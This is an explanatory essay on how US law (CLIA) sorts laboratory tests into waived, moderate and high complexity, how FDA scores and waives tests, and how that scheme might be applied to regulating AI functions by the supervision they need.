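# Sorting AI functions by complexity, as laboratory tests are sorted

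## Who may run a laboratory test under American law

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a federal law, govern nearly all testing of human specimens for medical purposes in the United States. Under CLIA, a pharmacy worker with no laboratory training can run a urine pregnancy test. A hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from a urine sample to find the cause of an infection must follow much stricter rules. Its staff must meet federal qualifications, an outside body sends it samples to test at least twice a year and grades the results, and inspectors normally visit every two years.

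*Laboratory Requirements*, the CLIA regulations in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines a laboratory as any facility that examines material from the human body in order to diagnose, prevent or treat disease or to assess someone's health. A pharmacy counter or an ambulance can therefore qualify. The chemistry of a pregnancy strip is built in, so the operator, meaning the person who runs the test, only has to wait and compare colours. Someone who cultures urine has to spread the sample on a growth medium, keep it at the right temperature, usually overnight, and then judge which colonies matter and which are contamination. This leaves many more chances for error, and a mistake may go unnoticed. CLIA sorts tests by how hard they are to run correctly, and the rules a laboratory must meet depend on which tests it runs.

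Regulators assign complexity categories to test systems, not to diseases or testing locations. A quick test that detects the antigen of group A streptococcus directly on a throat swab is waived, so people without laboratory training may run it and nobody routinely inspects them. A throat culture, which can find the same bacterium, is not waived. CDC's *Test Complexities* also warns against assuming that a test is waived because someone performs it at the bedside. The regulations define a test system as the instructions together with the equipment, reagents and supplies. Because the instructions are part of what the government categorised, a laboratory that modifies a test from its approved instructions is running a high complexity test, however simple the original was.

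### Why Congress acted, and which agency does what

Congress passed CLIA on 31 October 1988. AAMA's *Clinical Laboratory Testing* (2025), a course for medical assistants, traces the law to concern about inaccurate Pap tests, in which a technician looks through a microscope at cells from the cervix for early signs of cancer. The statute, found in the U.S. Code under *Certification of laboratories*, still calls for a limit on the number of slides one person may screen in 24 hours and a record of the hours each person spends screening. Laboratories must have rules for rechecking slides that a screener has called benign, and after an abnormal result they must review the same patient's earlier slides. All screening must take place on the premises of a certified laboratory. These rules reflect a fear that hurried people were missing cancers in work that depends on a trained eye. CLIA was primarily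 an attempt to tighten control over skilled work, and the waiver was an exception for tests that seemed not to need that control.

The detailed rules took effect in 1992 and at first waived only eight tests. Three agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) run the system, with duties that NIH's *CLIA Waived Tests* describes as non-overlapping. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which category a commercial test belongs to, usually when it reviews the test before sale. A separate agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), oversees the sites that use the tests. It issues their certificates, collects their fees, inspects them and penalises violations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mostly gives technical advice, though it also categorises tests that are not sold commercially. When the programme began, the department also set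 up a 20-member advisory committee drawn from laboratory medicine, pathology, public health and clinical practice, and including consumer representatives.

### What moderate and high complexity tests demand

CLIA sorts laboratory tests into three categories: waived, moderate complexity and high complexity. A test is waived if it is simple and carries what the statute calls "an insignificant risk of an erroneous result". FDA scores the remaining tests on seven criteria, including the knowledge and judgement a test requires, and uses the total to classify each as moderate or high complexity. According to CDC, the standards for these two categories differ only in their personnel requirements.

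According to the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, a high school diploma can be enough to run moderate complexity tests, while high complexity tests generally require at least a two-year associate's degree in a chemical, physical or biological science. Where a state requires a licence, the person running the test needs that too. Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to vary the qualifications by the type of test and by the "risks and consequences of erroneous results", so the harm a wrong result could do was meant to count alongside the difficulty of the test.

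The remaining duties are the same for both categories, and two of them have names that are easy to confuse. Quality control means running samples whose values the operator already knows, to check that the test is working. A technician who is about to measure patients' blood sugar first runs a control solution, and if the reading falls outside its expected range, she holds back the patients' results until she has found the fault.

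In proficiency testing, the person running the test does not know the right answer. An outside programme approved by CMS sends the laboratory unknown samples, which it must treat exactly as it treats specimens from patients. It may not send them to another laboratory for analysis. The programme then grades the answers. For a test that yields a number, the target may be the average of all the participating laboratories' answers, after the programme excludes those more than three standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers scatter) from the first average. A laboratory's answer must fall within a fixed margin of the target. If the laboratory fails to reach the minimum score in one round, its performance is "unsatisfactory". If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, its performance is "unsuccessful", and the government can order training, technical help or extra proficiency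 testing, or impose penalties. The statute requires testing every quarter but lets the department reduce the frequency for technical reasons, to no fewer than two rounds a year.

Quality control catches problems on the day of testing, such as a bad batch of reagent or a drifting instrument. Proficiency testing is more likely to show that a laboratory is consistently wrong, perhaps because everyone there learned the same bad habit. Both checks depend on samples with a known or agreed answer.

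A new laboratory that wants to run moderate or high complexity tests first receives a registration certificate, which allows it to work until an inspection shows whether it complies with the federal rules. It can then hold a certificate of compliance, with a government inspection about every two years, or join a private non-profit accreditation scheme whose standards are at least as strict as the federal ones. CMS inspects a sample of the accredited laboratories itself to check whether the accreditors are missing problems. A laboratory that breaks the rules may be fined or lose its certificate. It may also lose its Medicare and Medicaid payments, which for many would be the more serious penalty. CMS's *Supporting Statement* (2026) puts the number of laboratories subject to the government's two-yearly inspections at 17,297, or roughly 8,650 inspections a year.

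One small group of moderate complexity tests, called provider-performed microscopy, is exempt from the routine inspection every two years. In these tests, a doctor, a dentist or a practitioner such as a nurse midwife may look at certain specimens, such as urine sediment or a skin scraping, under a microscope during the patient's visit. The specimens spoil quickly, so sending them to a better laboratory could make the result worse, and no control sample exists that would check the whole procedure. The rules on staff, quality and proficiency testing still apply where they are relevant. Instead of inspections, the law relies on the training of the person at the microscope, whereas a waiver relies on the simplicity of the test and sets no requirements for the person running it.

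### What a waived site must do

A site that runs only waived tests applies to CMS for a certificate of waiver. It lists its tests, their methods and yearly volumes, and its staff's qualifications, though none are required. It pays a fee, which can be no more than nominal according to a 2023 rule in the Federal Register, and renews the certificate every two years. It must notify the Department of Health and Human Services within 30 days if its owner, name, location or director changes, and before it runs any test outside the waived list.

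The site's only duty in the testing itself is to follow the manufacturer's instructions. CLIA does not require it to train anyone, run controls or enrol in proficiency testing, but it must run a control sample if the instructions include one. In effect, the manufacturer writes most of the rules for the test's users, and FDA's review of the product before sale replaces much of the checking that inspectors and outside samples provide for other laboratories. A hospital laboratory with a full certificate gets the same relief for any waived tests it runs, since the staff and quality rules for its other tests do not apply to them.

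The statute exempts laboratories with a certificate of waiver from its subsections on standards and inspections, but the regulations make consent to inspection a condition of getting the certificate. Inspectors may come, with or without warning, if the department has substantive reason to believe that the site poses an imminent and serious risk to health, or if a member of the public complains. They may also come at random to check whether the site is running tests it should not, or to gather information on whether a test should be waived. A site that refuses inspection can lose its certificate and its public payments. Under the eCFR's inspection rules, waived sites have no routine inspection every two years, and many may never be inspected.

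### How many sites are waived

Most American laboratory sites now work this way. *CMS CLIA Update* (Brandush, 2024) gives the following numbers for October 2024. Each share is the number divided by the total of 314,895.

| Certificate | What the site may run | Routine inspection | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Waived tests only | None | 255,549 | 81% |
| Provider-performed microscopy | Listed microscopy, plus waived tests | None | 25,661 | 8% |
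| Compliance | Any category it qualifies for | Government, about every two years | 17,603 | 6% |
| Accreditation | Any category it qualifies for | Private accreditor | 16,082 | 5% |

The share of sites with certificates of waiver has grown since the 1990s. CMS's *CLIA Historical Numbers* (2022) shows 67,294 certificates of waiver in 1993, or 44% of all sites in the states where the federal programme applies. By 2004 the figure was 105,138 out of about 180,000, or 58%, and by 2021 it was 246,358, or 79%. (These older counts leave out states such as New York and Washington that run their own programmes, so they are closely but not exactly comparable with the 2024 figures.) The pandemic accounts for part of the rise, with about 54,000 waived sites added between 2019 and 2021. But the trend is much older, and CMS attributes it to new technology, the way insurers pay, and the growing number and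 variety of waived tests.

The number of sites holding certificates of compliance or accreditation, the two kinds that carry the full set of rules and regular inspection, fell from about 68,500 in 1993 to fewer than 34,000 in 2024. Congress built the system to put laboratories under inspection, but about nine in ten sites, including the microscopy sites, now receive no routine inspection.

These counts are of sites, which differ widely in how much testing they do. Howerton, Anderson and colleagues, in the CDC report *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites*, found that sites with certificates of waiver made up 58% of the total but did less than a tenth of the country's testing. Hospitals and large reference laboratories still did most of the testing. A typical waived site is a doctor's office or nursing home that runs a handful of tests, most often blood glucose, a urine dipstick,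 a check for hidden blood in stool, a pregnancy test or a throat swab for streptococcus. But the list of waived tests had grown from the original eight to about 1,600 test systems for at least 76 substances or organisms, and the share of testing done at these sites was rising every year. Some of the results were important, since waived tests by then included HIV antibody tests and the clotting tests that doctors use to adjust doses of blood-thinning drugs.

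### From tests to AI functions

The people who run CLIA have begun to consider artificial intelligence as it is used in laboratories. The subject was on the agenda of their advisory committee, CLIAC, in April 2024 (*Summary Report*, 2024). According to ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, the committee was considering what standards would ensure that knowledgeable scientists still performed and interpreted the tests.

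Could a public authority sort AI functions the way CLIA sorts laboratory tests? An AI function is one stated job that an AI system does for stated users, such as renewing a prescription or checking a retinal photograph for signs of eye disease. Expert supervision means that a qualified person approves or checks the system's output before or after it takes effect. The amount of supervision now often depends on the profession or institution in which someone uses the system, as if the rules for a pregnancy test depended on the building it was in. Under a system like CLIA's, the authority would instead rate each function by how hard it is to use correctly and how likely it is to go wrong, then decide which functions need expert supervision and which an ordinary person may use alone.

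## How a test's complexity is scored

When FDA clears or approves a laboratory test for sale, a reviewer scores its complexity from the package insert. The reviewer grades what the operator has to do against seven criteria, giving 1, 2 or 3 on each, and adds up the grades. A total of 12 or less makes the test moderate complexity, and anything above 12 makes it high complexity. CDC did this work until 31 January 2000, when FDA took over so that manufacturers could deal with a single agency. According to FDA's *Administrative Procedures for CLIA Categorization* (2017), the agency tries to tell the manufacturer the category within two weeks of letting the test onto the market.

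The criteria and the conditions for the lowest and highest grades are in the eCFR, and the table below shortens them.

| Criterion | What earns a 1 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Minimal technical knowledge, which the operator can pick up on the job | Specialised scientific and technical knowledge |
| Training and experience | Minimal training and limited experience | Specialised training, or perhaps substantial experience |
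| Reagents and materials | Stable materials that come premeasured or need no special handling | Materials that may spoil and need special handling, or that the operator may have to weigh or measure |
| Operational steps | Steps that run automatically or are easy to control | Steps that need close monitoring, and perhaps exact timing, temperature or pipetting |
| Calibration, quality control and proficiency testing materials | Stable and readily available materials | Materials that may spoil or, for quality control, may not exist |
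| Troubleshooting and maintenance | Faults that correct themselves or have clear remedies, and easy maintenance | Faults that call for decisions and intervention, or maintenance that takes special skill |
| Interpretation and judgement | Minimal interpretation to run the test and limited judgement to solve problems | Extensive independent interpretation, both to run the test and to solve problems |

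The reviewer gives a 2 when a test falls between the descriptions for a 1 and a 3. For most criteria, a test must meet every condition for a 1 but only one condition for a 3. For example, a test whose control samples spoil quickly can get a 3 for its materials even if everything else in the kit keeps for years. Interpretation and judgement is an exception, because a test gets a 3 only if both running it and solving problems require extensive interpretation.

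### Two tests scored

To run a test with a small blood analyser on a clinic's desk, the operator puts a drop of blood into a sealed cartridge that already holds the reagents, slides it into the machine and reads a number off the screen. The grades below compare this test with a urine culture done by hand. They are illustrations, not official scores.

| Criterion | Cartridge analyser | Grade | Manual urine culture | Grade |
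|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learned on the job | 1 | Which bacteria cause infection and which are contaminants | 3 |
| Training and experience | A short demonstration | 1 | Long practice at recognising colonies | 3 |
| Reagents and materials | Premeasured in the cartridge | 1 | Ready-made plates that need cold storage and expire | 2 |
| Operational steps | The machine does them | 1 | Spreading, incubating, regrowing single colonies, further tests | 3 |
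| Control materials | Control liquid that keeps for a limited time once open | 2 | Living control strains that the laboratory must maintain | 2 |
| Troubleshooting | An error code and a fresh cartridge | 1 | The operator must work out why a plate failed | 3 |
| Interpretation and judgement | Reads a number | 1 | Decides which growth matters | 3 |
| **Total** | Moderate complexity | **8** | High complexity | **19** |

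The official categories match this scoring. HHS listed a portable blood analyser, the Abaxis Piccolo, as moderate complexity in the Federal Register's *Notice of Specific List for Categorization of Laboratory Test Systems* (1996). When several commenters asked HHS to move throat and urine cultures to moderate complexity, it refused, replying in the Federal Register's *Specific List for Categorization of Laboratory Test Systems, Assays, and Examinations* (1995) that identifying an organism takes significant knowledge, training and interpretation, whatever part of the body the sample came from. If each of those three demands is graded 3, the test is high complexity regardless of the other four grades, since even four 1s bring the total to 13.

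### What the addition does

There is a quick way to see where a test will land. Seven 2s make 14, each 3 adds a point to that and each 1 takes a point away:

total = 14 + (number of 3s) − (number of 1s)

A test is therefore moderate complexity only if its 1s outnumber its 3s by at least two.

| Grades | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 1s | 7 | Moderate |
| One 3, six 1s | 9 | Moderate |
| Two 3s, one 2, four 1s | 12 | Moderate |
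| Two 3s, two 2s, three 1s | 13 | High |
| Three 3s, four 1s | 13 | High |
| Seven 2s | 14 | High |

In principle, a test could score 3 for needing extensive expert judgement and 1 on each of the other six criteria, and still be moderate complexity with a total of 9. The government's laboratory advisers raised this problem at their first meeting, in October 1992, where some members disliked giving all seven criteria equal weight and asked whether knowledge and judgement should count for more. According to the minutes, CLIAC (1992), CDC replied that tests needing expert judgement tend to need knowledge and training too. It said that every test with one 3 had at least one more, and that all of those tests had been rated high complexity. CDC's reply applied to the tests of 1992, but a later device could automate every step except a difficult final judgement, and its test could then be rated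 moderate complexity.

Members also thought the cut-off was arbitrary. CDC explained that it had started from 14, the total for a test graded 2 on every criterion, and thought it right to go one point lower. Staff looked closely at tests scoring 12, 13 or 14, usually with a specialist consultant. That is a sensible precaution, but it shows that CDC did not trust the total alone near the cut-off.

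A single point could decide whether a test for HDL, the "good" cholesterol, was rated moderate or high complexity. Many of these tests required the operator to add a reagent that separated out the other cholesterol, then judge whether the remaining liquid was clear enough to analyse. Early in 1993, 124 of the 130 HDL tests on the market were rated high complexity. The advisers disagreed about whether a high school graduate could learn to make that judgement on the job. A subcommittee took a borderline Kodak analyser as its test case. It voted three to one to lower the grade for judgement and four to none to lower the grade for training, but split on whether to lower the grade for knowledge. According to the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, in *HDL Cholesterol Test CLIA Complexity Categorization*, the votes amounted to a recommendation, not binding on the full committee, to rate the Kodak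 test moderate complexity.

By July 1993 CDC had moved 16 HDL tests from high to moderate complexity, leaving 22 moderate and 109 high. One organisation wanted every HDL test to score 3 for training and for control materials, while other commenters wanted the reagent score cut from 2 to 1 on certain tests. HHS agreed in 1995 to score reagents 1 where the equipment added the reagent automatically or the manufacturer supplied a ready-filled tube, which moved four more procedures to moderate complexity. In 1996 CDC waived one device, the Cholestech LDX, for HDL among other measurements, so HDL tests then fell into all three categories.

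HHS received 435 comments on its first 10,000 categorisations and changed about 1% of them. The Gray Sheet reported that HHS took the small number of comments as proof of the system's "merit and credibility". This is weak evidence, because the published lists gave each test's category but not its seven grades, so a laboratory that disagreed with a category could not see which grade to dispute. HHS agreed to release the scores to people who asked for them.

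The lowest possible total is 7, which is still moderate complexity, so a test cannot be waived through its score. FDA's *CLIA Categorizations* explains that FDA treats a test as waived if the regulations list it or if FDA has cleared it for home use. Otherwise, the manufacturer of a moderate complexity test has to apply separately for a waiver, with evidence that the test is simple and accurate.

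### What the score measures

All seven criteria describe the demands on the operator, so a very sophisticated machine can score low. In 1995 a commenter asked HHS to move large haematology analysers, which count and sort blood cells, up to high complexity. HHS refused, saying that the machines apply several scientific principles at once but that running them does not take extensive intervention or highly specialised knowledge. The next year a commenter again argued for the change, on the grounds that abnormal blood is harder to analyse than normal blood. HHS replied that the machine works out the result by itself, so the operator needs the same skill either way.

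The same reasoning applies to molecular tests in sealed cartridges. Inside the cartridge, the device breaks open cells, copies a stretch of genetic material many times and detects the copies. A technologist who did this by hand would have to measure tiny volumes, control the temperature closely and keep stray genetic material out of the sample, and the test would probably score 3 each for knowledge, training and operational steps. With the cartridge, the operator adds the sample, closes the lid and presses start. The chemistry is equally complex, but the cartridge version would score near the bottom of the moderate range.

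Automation lowers the score only if it takes work away from the operator. The maker of the MAST CLA system, an allergy test, offered a new instrument that developed and read the results automatically. A commenter asked HHS to lower the test's category. HHS kept the test at high complexity because the operator still had to prepare several reagents, inject the specimen with a syringe, and time and wash each stage by hand.

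HHS also splits a procedure when the operator's task changes partway through. Reporting that nothing has grown on a culture plate is moderate complexity, while interpreting whatever has grown is high complexity. A person qualified only for the moderate task can report "growth" and refer the plate to someone else. Examining a normal blood smear under a microscope is moderate complexity, but examining an abnormal one is high complexity because the operator must recognise many more kinds of cell.

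The score measures how complex a test is to run, not how accurate it is. HHS warned in both notices that it had assessed "the complexity of the operation of the test procedure" and had not evaluated data on how well the test performs.

The criteria also leave out harm, although Congress had wanted staff qualifications to reflect the consequences of errors. For example, HHS rated maternal alpha-fetoprotein, a blood test that doctors use to look for certain malformations in a fetus, as high complexity. It justified the rating by the work involved, such as combining the measurement with the number of weeks of pregnancy to get a reportable result, and did not mention what a wrong result could lead a family to do.

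Some advisers objected in 1992 that the criteria did not account for harm. CDC answered that any wrong result can hurt a patient and that complicated tests produce more wrong results, so the criteria covered harm to that extent. CDC had not found a valid way to set an acceptable level of risk, because it would have had to estimate how likely someone was to act on a wrong result and what would happen to the patient if they did. CDC's answer covers how often errors happen but not how bad they are. Two equally easy tests get the same score even if an error on one means the patient needs a second visit and an error on the other leaves a serious infection untreated.

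In 1995 HHS accepted part of the criticism. It agreed, in the Federal Register's *CLIA Program; Categorization and Certification Requirements for a New Subcategory* (1995), that many accurate, easy tests had to meet all the requirements for moderate complexity because they did not qualify for waiver. It proposed a subcategory called "accurate and precise technology", with lighter staff rules and random inspections of about 5% of sites a year. Manufacturers would have had to prove that their tests were accurate, and HHS expected about 500 test systems, mostly small automated analysers, to qualify. Today's regulations contain no such subcategory. Similar complaints continue. CLN, the magazine of the laboratory association ADLM, has reported the argument that staff requirements for moderate and high complexity testing have hardly changed since 1988, despite increased automation.

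### Tests without a score, and tests that someone has changed

A test that nobody has categorised counts as high complexity until the government reviews it, which puts the burden on whoever wants lighter rules. This default caused trouble in the early years, when manufacturers complained that new products were reaching the market without a category, as Medtech Insight reported. A manufacturer that disagrees with a category can ask for another review, but only with new information and no more than once a year.

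Tests that a laboratory develops or modifies also start as high complexity. For example, if a clinic has a waived strip for detecting streptococcus in throat swabs and starts using it on swabs from skin wounds, it is running a high complexity test, which its certificate of waiver does not cover. The strip is no harder to dip, but the reviewers never considered that use.

Applying the default requires knowing where a test begins and ends, which has become harder as laboratories send data elsewhere for analysis. In CDC's *April 2023 Interim Report to CLIAC* (2023), a workgroup proposed that the test system should include any analysis and interpretation of a laboratory's data done at another site.

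### Microscopy by the patient's own clinician

Provider-performed microscopy, which is exempt from routine inspection, does not fit this scheme neatly because the category depends partly on who does the test. The test must be of moderate complexity, use an ordinary microscope, involve a perishable specimen that needs little preparation, and lack a full control sample. The clinician must also perform it personally, on a specimen from their own patient or a patient of their practice. Nine procedures qualify, including the search for pinworm eggs and the examination of urine sediment.

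The category began in January 1993 for physicians only. In the Federal Register's *CLIA Program; Categorization of Tests and Personnel Modifications* (1995), HHS opened it to dentists and to practitioners such as nurse midwives. HHS had received about 2,200 comments, most of them about who should be allowed to do the work. Laboratory organisations wanted to keep the category to physicians, while groups representing physicians and other practitioners wanted to widen it. HHS refused to add Gram stains, which colour bacteria to tell them apart, because the specimens do not spoil quickly, control materials exist and the staining takes several critical steps. It also rejected a proposal to let specialists do extra tests in their own fields, because it had no good way to check their training in each one.

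Many commenters wanted HHS to waive the whole group of microscopy tests. HHS replied that the tests are not simple, because telling cells from debris under a microscope takes "substantial training, experience, and specific knowledge" and a high level of interpretive skill. That is close to the regulations' description of a 3. Graded on those terms, the tests would have scored 3s for knowledge, training and judgement and at least 13 in total, which would make them high complexity, but they are classed as moderate. Three weeks later HHS explained that microscopy scored as moderate when it did not require extensive knowledge, training or judgement. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and they support the advisers' early worry that the grades depend on who does the grading.

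Because of the condition on who does the test, a laboratory professional may not do the microscopy under a certificate for provider-performed microscopy, even if she is qualified to do the same examination in a laboratory with a fuller certificate, according to the Joint Commission's *Provider Performed Microscopy Procedure (PPMP)*. A physician who seldom uses a microscope may do it, so the rule does not select the most skilled microscopist, though it makes sense as a way to get a perishable specimen examined during the visit. Since 28 December 2024, federal rules have also required the directors of these sites to ensure that the people doing the microscopy are qualified. In New York, that means licensed health professionals working within the scope of their licence, according to the Wadsworth Center (2025), the state's public health laboratory.

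## What a test must show to be waived

Since no score can get a test waived, waiver depends on a separate standard in the U.S. Code, at 42 U.S.C. 263a(d)(3). Sites with a certificate of waiver may run any test that FDA has approved for home use. They may also run other tests that are simple and have "an insignificant risk of an erroneous result". The statute describes two kinds of test that count:

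- Branch A covers tests whose method is so simple and accurate that the user has only a negligible chance of getting a wrong result.
- Branch B covers tests that, in the government's judgement, pose "no unreasonable risk of harm to the patient if performed incorrectly".

Branch A is about how often users get a wrong result, and branch B is about what a wrong result does to the patient. A finger-prick test for HIV antibodies can pass branch A if the operator only has to put a drop of blood on a strip and look for a line, and almost nobody gets it wrong. But the test could hardly pass branch B, because an infected person who gets a wrong result may go untreated and infect others. CDC's *Waived Tests* lists HIV tests, along with blood glucose and clotting tests, among the waived tests whose errors can cause serious harm.

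The reverse can happen with a colour strip that shows how concentrated a person's urine is. Suppose a clinic uses the strip only to advise healthy patients on whether to drink more water, and one operator in ten picks the wrong shade. That is too many errors for branch A, but the strip might pass branch B because a patient who gets the wrong advice drinks an extra glass or two.

The statute gives both branches as examples of tests with an insignificant risk of a wrong result, but a strip that one person in ten misreads does not have an insignificant risk of error in the ordinary sense. Either "insignificant" covers the consequences of an error as well as its likelihood, or branch B adds very little. FDA's draft *Guidance for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Criteria for Waiver* (2001) left open the possibility that a simple but inaccurate test could be waived under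 branch B. Makers usually rely on branch A, and FDA has written its detailed advice on accuracy with that branch in mind.

### Three routes to a waiver

The regulations list some waived tests by name. HHS's *CLIA Program; Categorization of Waived Tests* (1995), a proposed rule, gives nine entries, including urine dipsticks, urine pregnancy tests, tests for hidden blood in stool, home glucose meters and the spun microhaematocrit. For a microhaematocrit, the operator spins a thin tube of blood in a centrifuge and measures how much of it is red cells. The government's laboratory advisers thought these tests had been chosen too subjectively and worried that some were too prone to error to stay on the list. HHS proposed to re-examine all of them against clearer criteria, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) still had the old criteria. It might be hard to get a waiver for the microhaematocrit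 on its merits now, because FDA regards spinning a sample in a centrifuge as a sign that a test is not simple.

A test that FDA has approved for home use gets its waiver automatically. HHS said in 1992 that clearance for home use was not enough by itself, but it reversed that position in 1995. Congress settled the matter in 1997 by moving home use out of the statute's list of examples and into a category of its own, as shown in CDC's marked-up copy, *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (2013). *Missing the Point (of Care)* (Boiani and Gerson, 2013) describes the kind of case that had made the old position look absurd. CDC had refused to waive a test that FDA had already approved for sale over the counter, so anyone could buy it and run it at home or in an office, but a waived laboratory could not use it. Automatic waiver fixes this, but it assumes that a test suitable for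 people checking themselves is also suitable for a clinic, where one employee could repeat the same mistake on every patient.

Any other maker has to apply to FDA with evidence. According to FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application*, the agency charges no fee and aims to decide within 150 days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel. If a maker applies for permission to sell the test and for a waiver at the same time, the target is 180 days. The studies cost far more than the paperwork. Boiani and Gerson cite an estimate of $350,000 per application from AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers.

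CDC had approved 12 waiver applications and denied 8 by May 1997, and FDA approved 15 and denied 16 in its financial years 2008 to 2012. The average review took 34 weeks under CDC and 32 under FDA. Boiani and Gerson, who are lawyers, saw this as proof that FDA had gone back to CDC's overly strict approach. The numbers are consistent with that, but they would look the same if FDA had received more weak applications.

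### What makes a test simple

FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) contains its current advice to applicants. The advice is not binding, so a maker can use another method that satisfies the statute. FDA rewrote the part on accuracy in 2020 and left the rest much as it had been since 2008.

A simple test uses an unprocessed specimen, such as urine, a throat swab or blood from a finger. Any mixing is as basic as adding one liquid to another. The device does the analysis automatically and gives a result that needs no calculation or interpretation, such as a number or a clear line. Maintenance is limited to changing a battery or a power cord. A quick reference guide, usually a page or two long, explains the steps in language that a seventh grader, aged about 12, could follow.

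FDA does not consider a test simple if it needs serum or plasma, because someone has to separate the liquid from the blood cells first. The same is true if the operator has to look at the sample and judge whether it is fit to use. The features of a simple test overlap with the low grades on the seven scoring criteria, but when FDA scores a test, six easy features can outweigh one hard one. For a waiver, needing serum is enough to keep a test from counting as simple, however easy everything else is.

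### Looking for ways to get it wrong

The maker next does a risk analysis, listing everything that could produce a wrong result. FDA suggests looking at the operator, the specimen, the reagents, the hardware and software, the calibration and the surroundings. Some possibilities are obvious, such as using an expired strip or adding reagents in the wrong order. Others are harder to foresee, such as a colour-blind operator misreading a result or someone putting the device on a sloping surface.

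The maker then runs flex studies, misusing or stressing the test to find where its results become wrong. In FDA's example, the instructions are to add three drops, and the maker tries every number from one to six.

| Drops added | 1 | 2 | 3 (as instructed) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

An operator who adds one drop too many or too few still gets the right answer, but one who adds only one drop or as many as six does not. In another example, a kit should be refrigerated at 2 to 4 °C. The maker stores kits at temperatures from 0 to 37 °C and finds that the test fails if the kit has frozen or has spent more than three days at 25 °C.

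Once the maker knows where the test fails, it has to show that something will stop or warn an operator who reaches that point. For the drops, this means repeating the tests with one drop and six drops and checking that the device or its control procedure signals an error. FDA's examples change one condition at a time. A maker that did only this would miss a kit that works with two drops, and works after two days in a warm room, but gives a wrong result when both happen together.

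FDA distinguishes fail-safe mechanisms, which prevent a wrong result from appearing, from failure alerts, which tell the operator that something is wrong and leave the operator to act. A device with a fail-safe may lock and give no reading if the strip has expired, a control has failed or its internal checks detect damage from a fall. A channel that lets the strip go in only one way is also a fail-safe. An alert might be a message that the reading is too high for the device to measure. FDA wants fail-safes wherever they are technically practicable and alerts for the remaining risks. This order makes sense because a busy operator can ignore an alert and report a wrong result.

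Control samples count as failure alerts. Many strips also have a built-in control line, but the line may show only that the operator added enough liquid, so FDA does not generally accept it as a substitute for a control sample. FDA recommends including control samples in the kit whenever feasible. In theory, a device's fail-safes could be good enough that it needed no control samples, but FDA was not aware of any such device.

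A waived site has to run only the controls that the maker includes in the test's instructions. FDA's suggested minimum includes running controls with each new lot or shipment, with each new operator, and once a month. The government's advisory committee had pressed for control requirements in the instructions to make up for staff who might lack experience, according to The Gray Sheet's *CLIAC Reaffirms Quality, Comparability In Waiver Criteria Proposal To HHS*.

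FDA also advises makers not to rely on training alone to prevent a possible harm. The person using the test strip may have had no training, while a lock-out works as well for a new employee as for an experienced one.

### Untrained operators at work

The next step is to study how the test performs when ordinary staff use it. FDA recommends using at least three sites that resemble the places where the test will be used, such as doctors' offices and outpatient clinics, with one to three untrained operators at each site and at least nine in all. The operators should already work at the site, have little or no experience of laboratory testing, and have never used the new test. FDA encourages makers to enrol the least trained people likely to run the test, and wants the operators to run it alongside their usual duties.

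The operators get only the instructions that will come with the product. Nobody may coach them, and they may not watch one another or discuss the test, but they may call a helpline if customers will have one. Afterwards they fill in a questionnaire, which may ask them to interpret pictures of positive, negative and invalid results. The maker also reports the education and experience of staff it could have enrolled but did not, which makes it harder to pick only the most capable people.

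For most designs, the samples should come from consecutive patients over about a month, and some should be close to the cut-off between results, where mistakes are most likely. An untrained operator tests one part of each sample and a trained operator tests the other, and neither knows the other's result. The maker must not delete outliers and must report how often each operator got an invalid result.

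The newer design uses only nine operators, whereas FDA's 2001 draft proposed at least 300 untrained users, each testing one specimen. The newer design shows how people perform over weeks of ordinary work, but it can easily miss a mistake that only some people make. If one operator in ten would consistently make a particular mistake, the chance that none of nine randomly chosen operators would make it is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Among 300 users, about 30 would make it.

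FDA offers four study designs and is willing to discuss others.

| Design | What untrained operators do | What their results are compared with | Where FDA thinks it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the new test | Trained operators' results on the same test | Most tests |
| 2 | Run the new test | Trained operators' results on the same test, using methods FDA developed for moving a test from an old system to a new one | Tests that produce a number, even if the operator sees only "positive" or "negative" |
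| 3 | Take part in usability studies, alongside flex studies | No direct comparison | Tests with very simple sample handling and similar patients in both settings, or small changes to a test that is already waived |
| 4 | Run the new test | Trained operators' results on an established method | Any suitable test, including joint applications for sale and waiver |

Under the guidance, results from trained and untrained operators should generally agree more closely when a test's errors could do more harm, and there is no single pass mark. Harm is not one of the seven scoring criteria, but here it affects how many errors FDA will accept as "negligible". An error rate that is tolerable for the urine strip could be far too high for the HIV test.

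### Whether agreement proves accuracy

Designs 1 and 2 reflect a change that Congress ordered in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Section 3057 required FDA to revise its advice on accuracy to include "the appropriate use of comparable performance" between a waived user and a user qualified for moderate complexity testing. A maker may now show that untrained operators get the same results as trained ones on the same test, instead of comparing the untrained operators' results directly with an established method.

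The dispute behind this change had been going on for about 20 years. Under CDC, a test had to be accurate in itself, as well as easy to use, to get a waiver. In 1997 Congress added the words "by the user" to branch A's reference to wrong results. Boiani and Gerson quote the House committee's explanation that waiver decisions should focus on operator error. FDA was to judge how well a test detects disease when it decided whether to allow the test on the market.

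FDA agreed at first, and its 2001 draft took "accurate" to mean that a test performs the same in the hands of untrained users and laboratory professionals. FDA's *Recommendations* (2008) instead defined an accurate test as one comparable to a method whose measurements trace back to a higher standard, usually a national or international one. For tests that give a number, untrained operators would run the new test while professionals ran that method, usually on at least 360 patient samples. Typically at least 95% of the new test's results had to fall within a set margin of the professionals' results, and none could be far enough off to endanger a patient. For haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, the margin was 7%.

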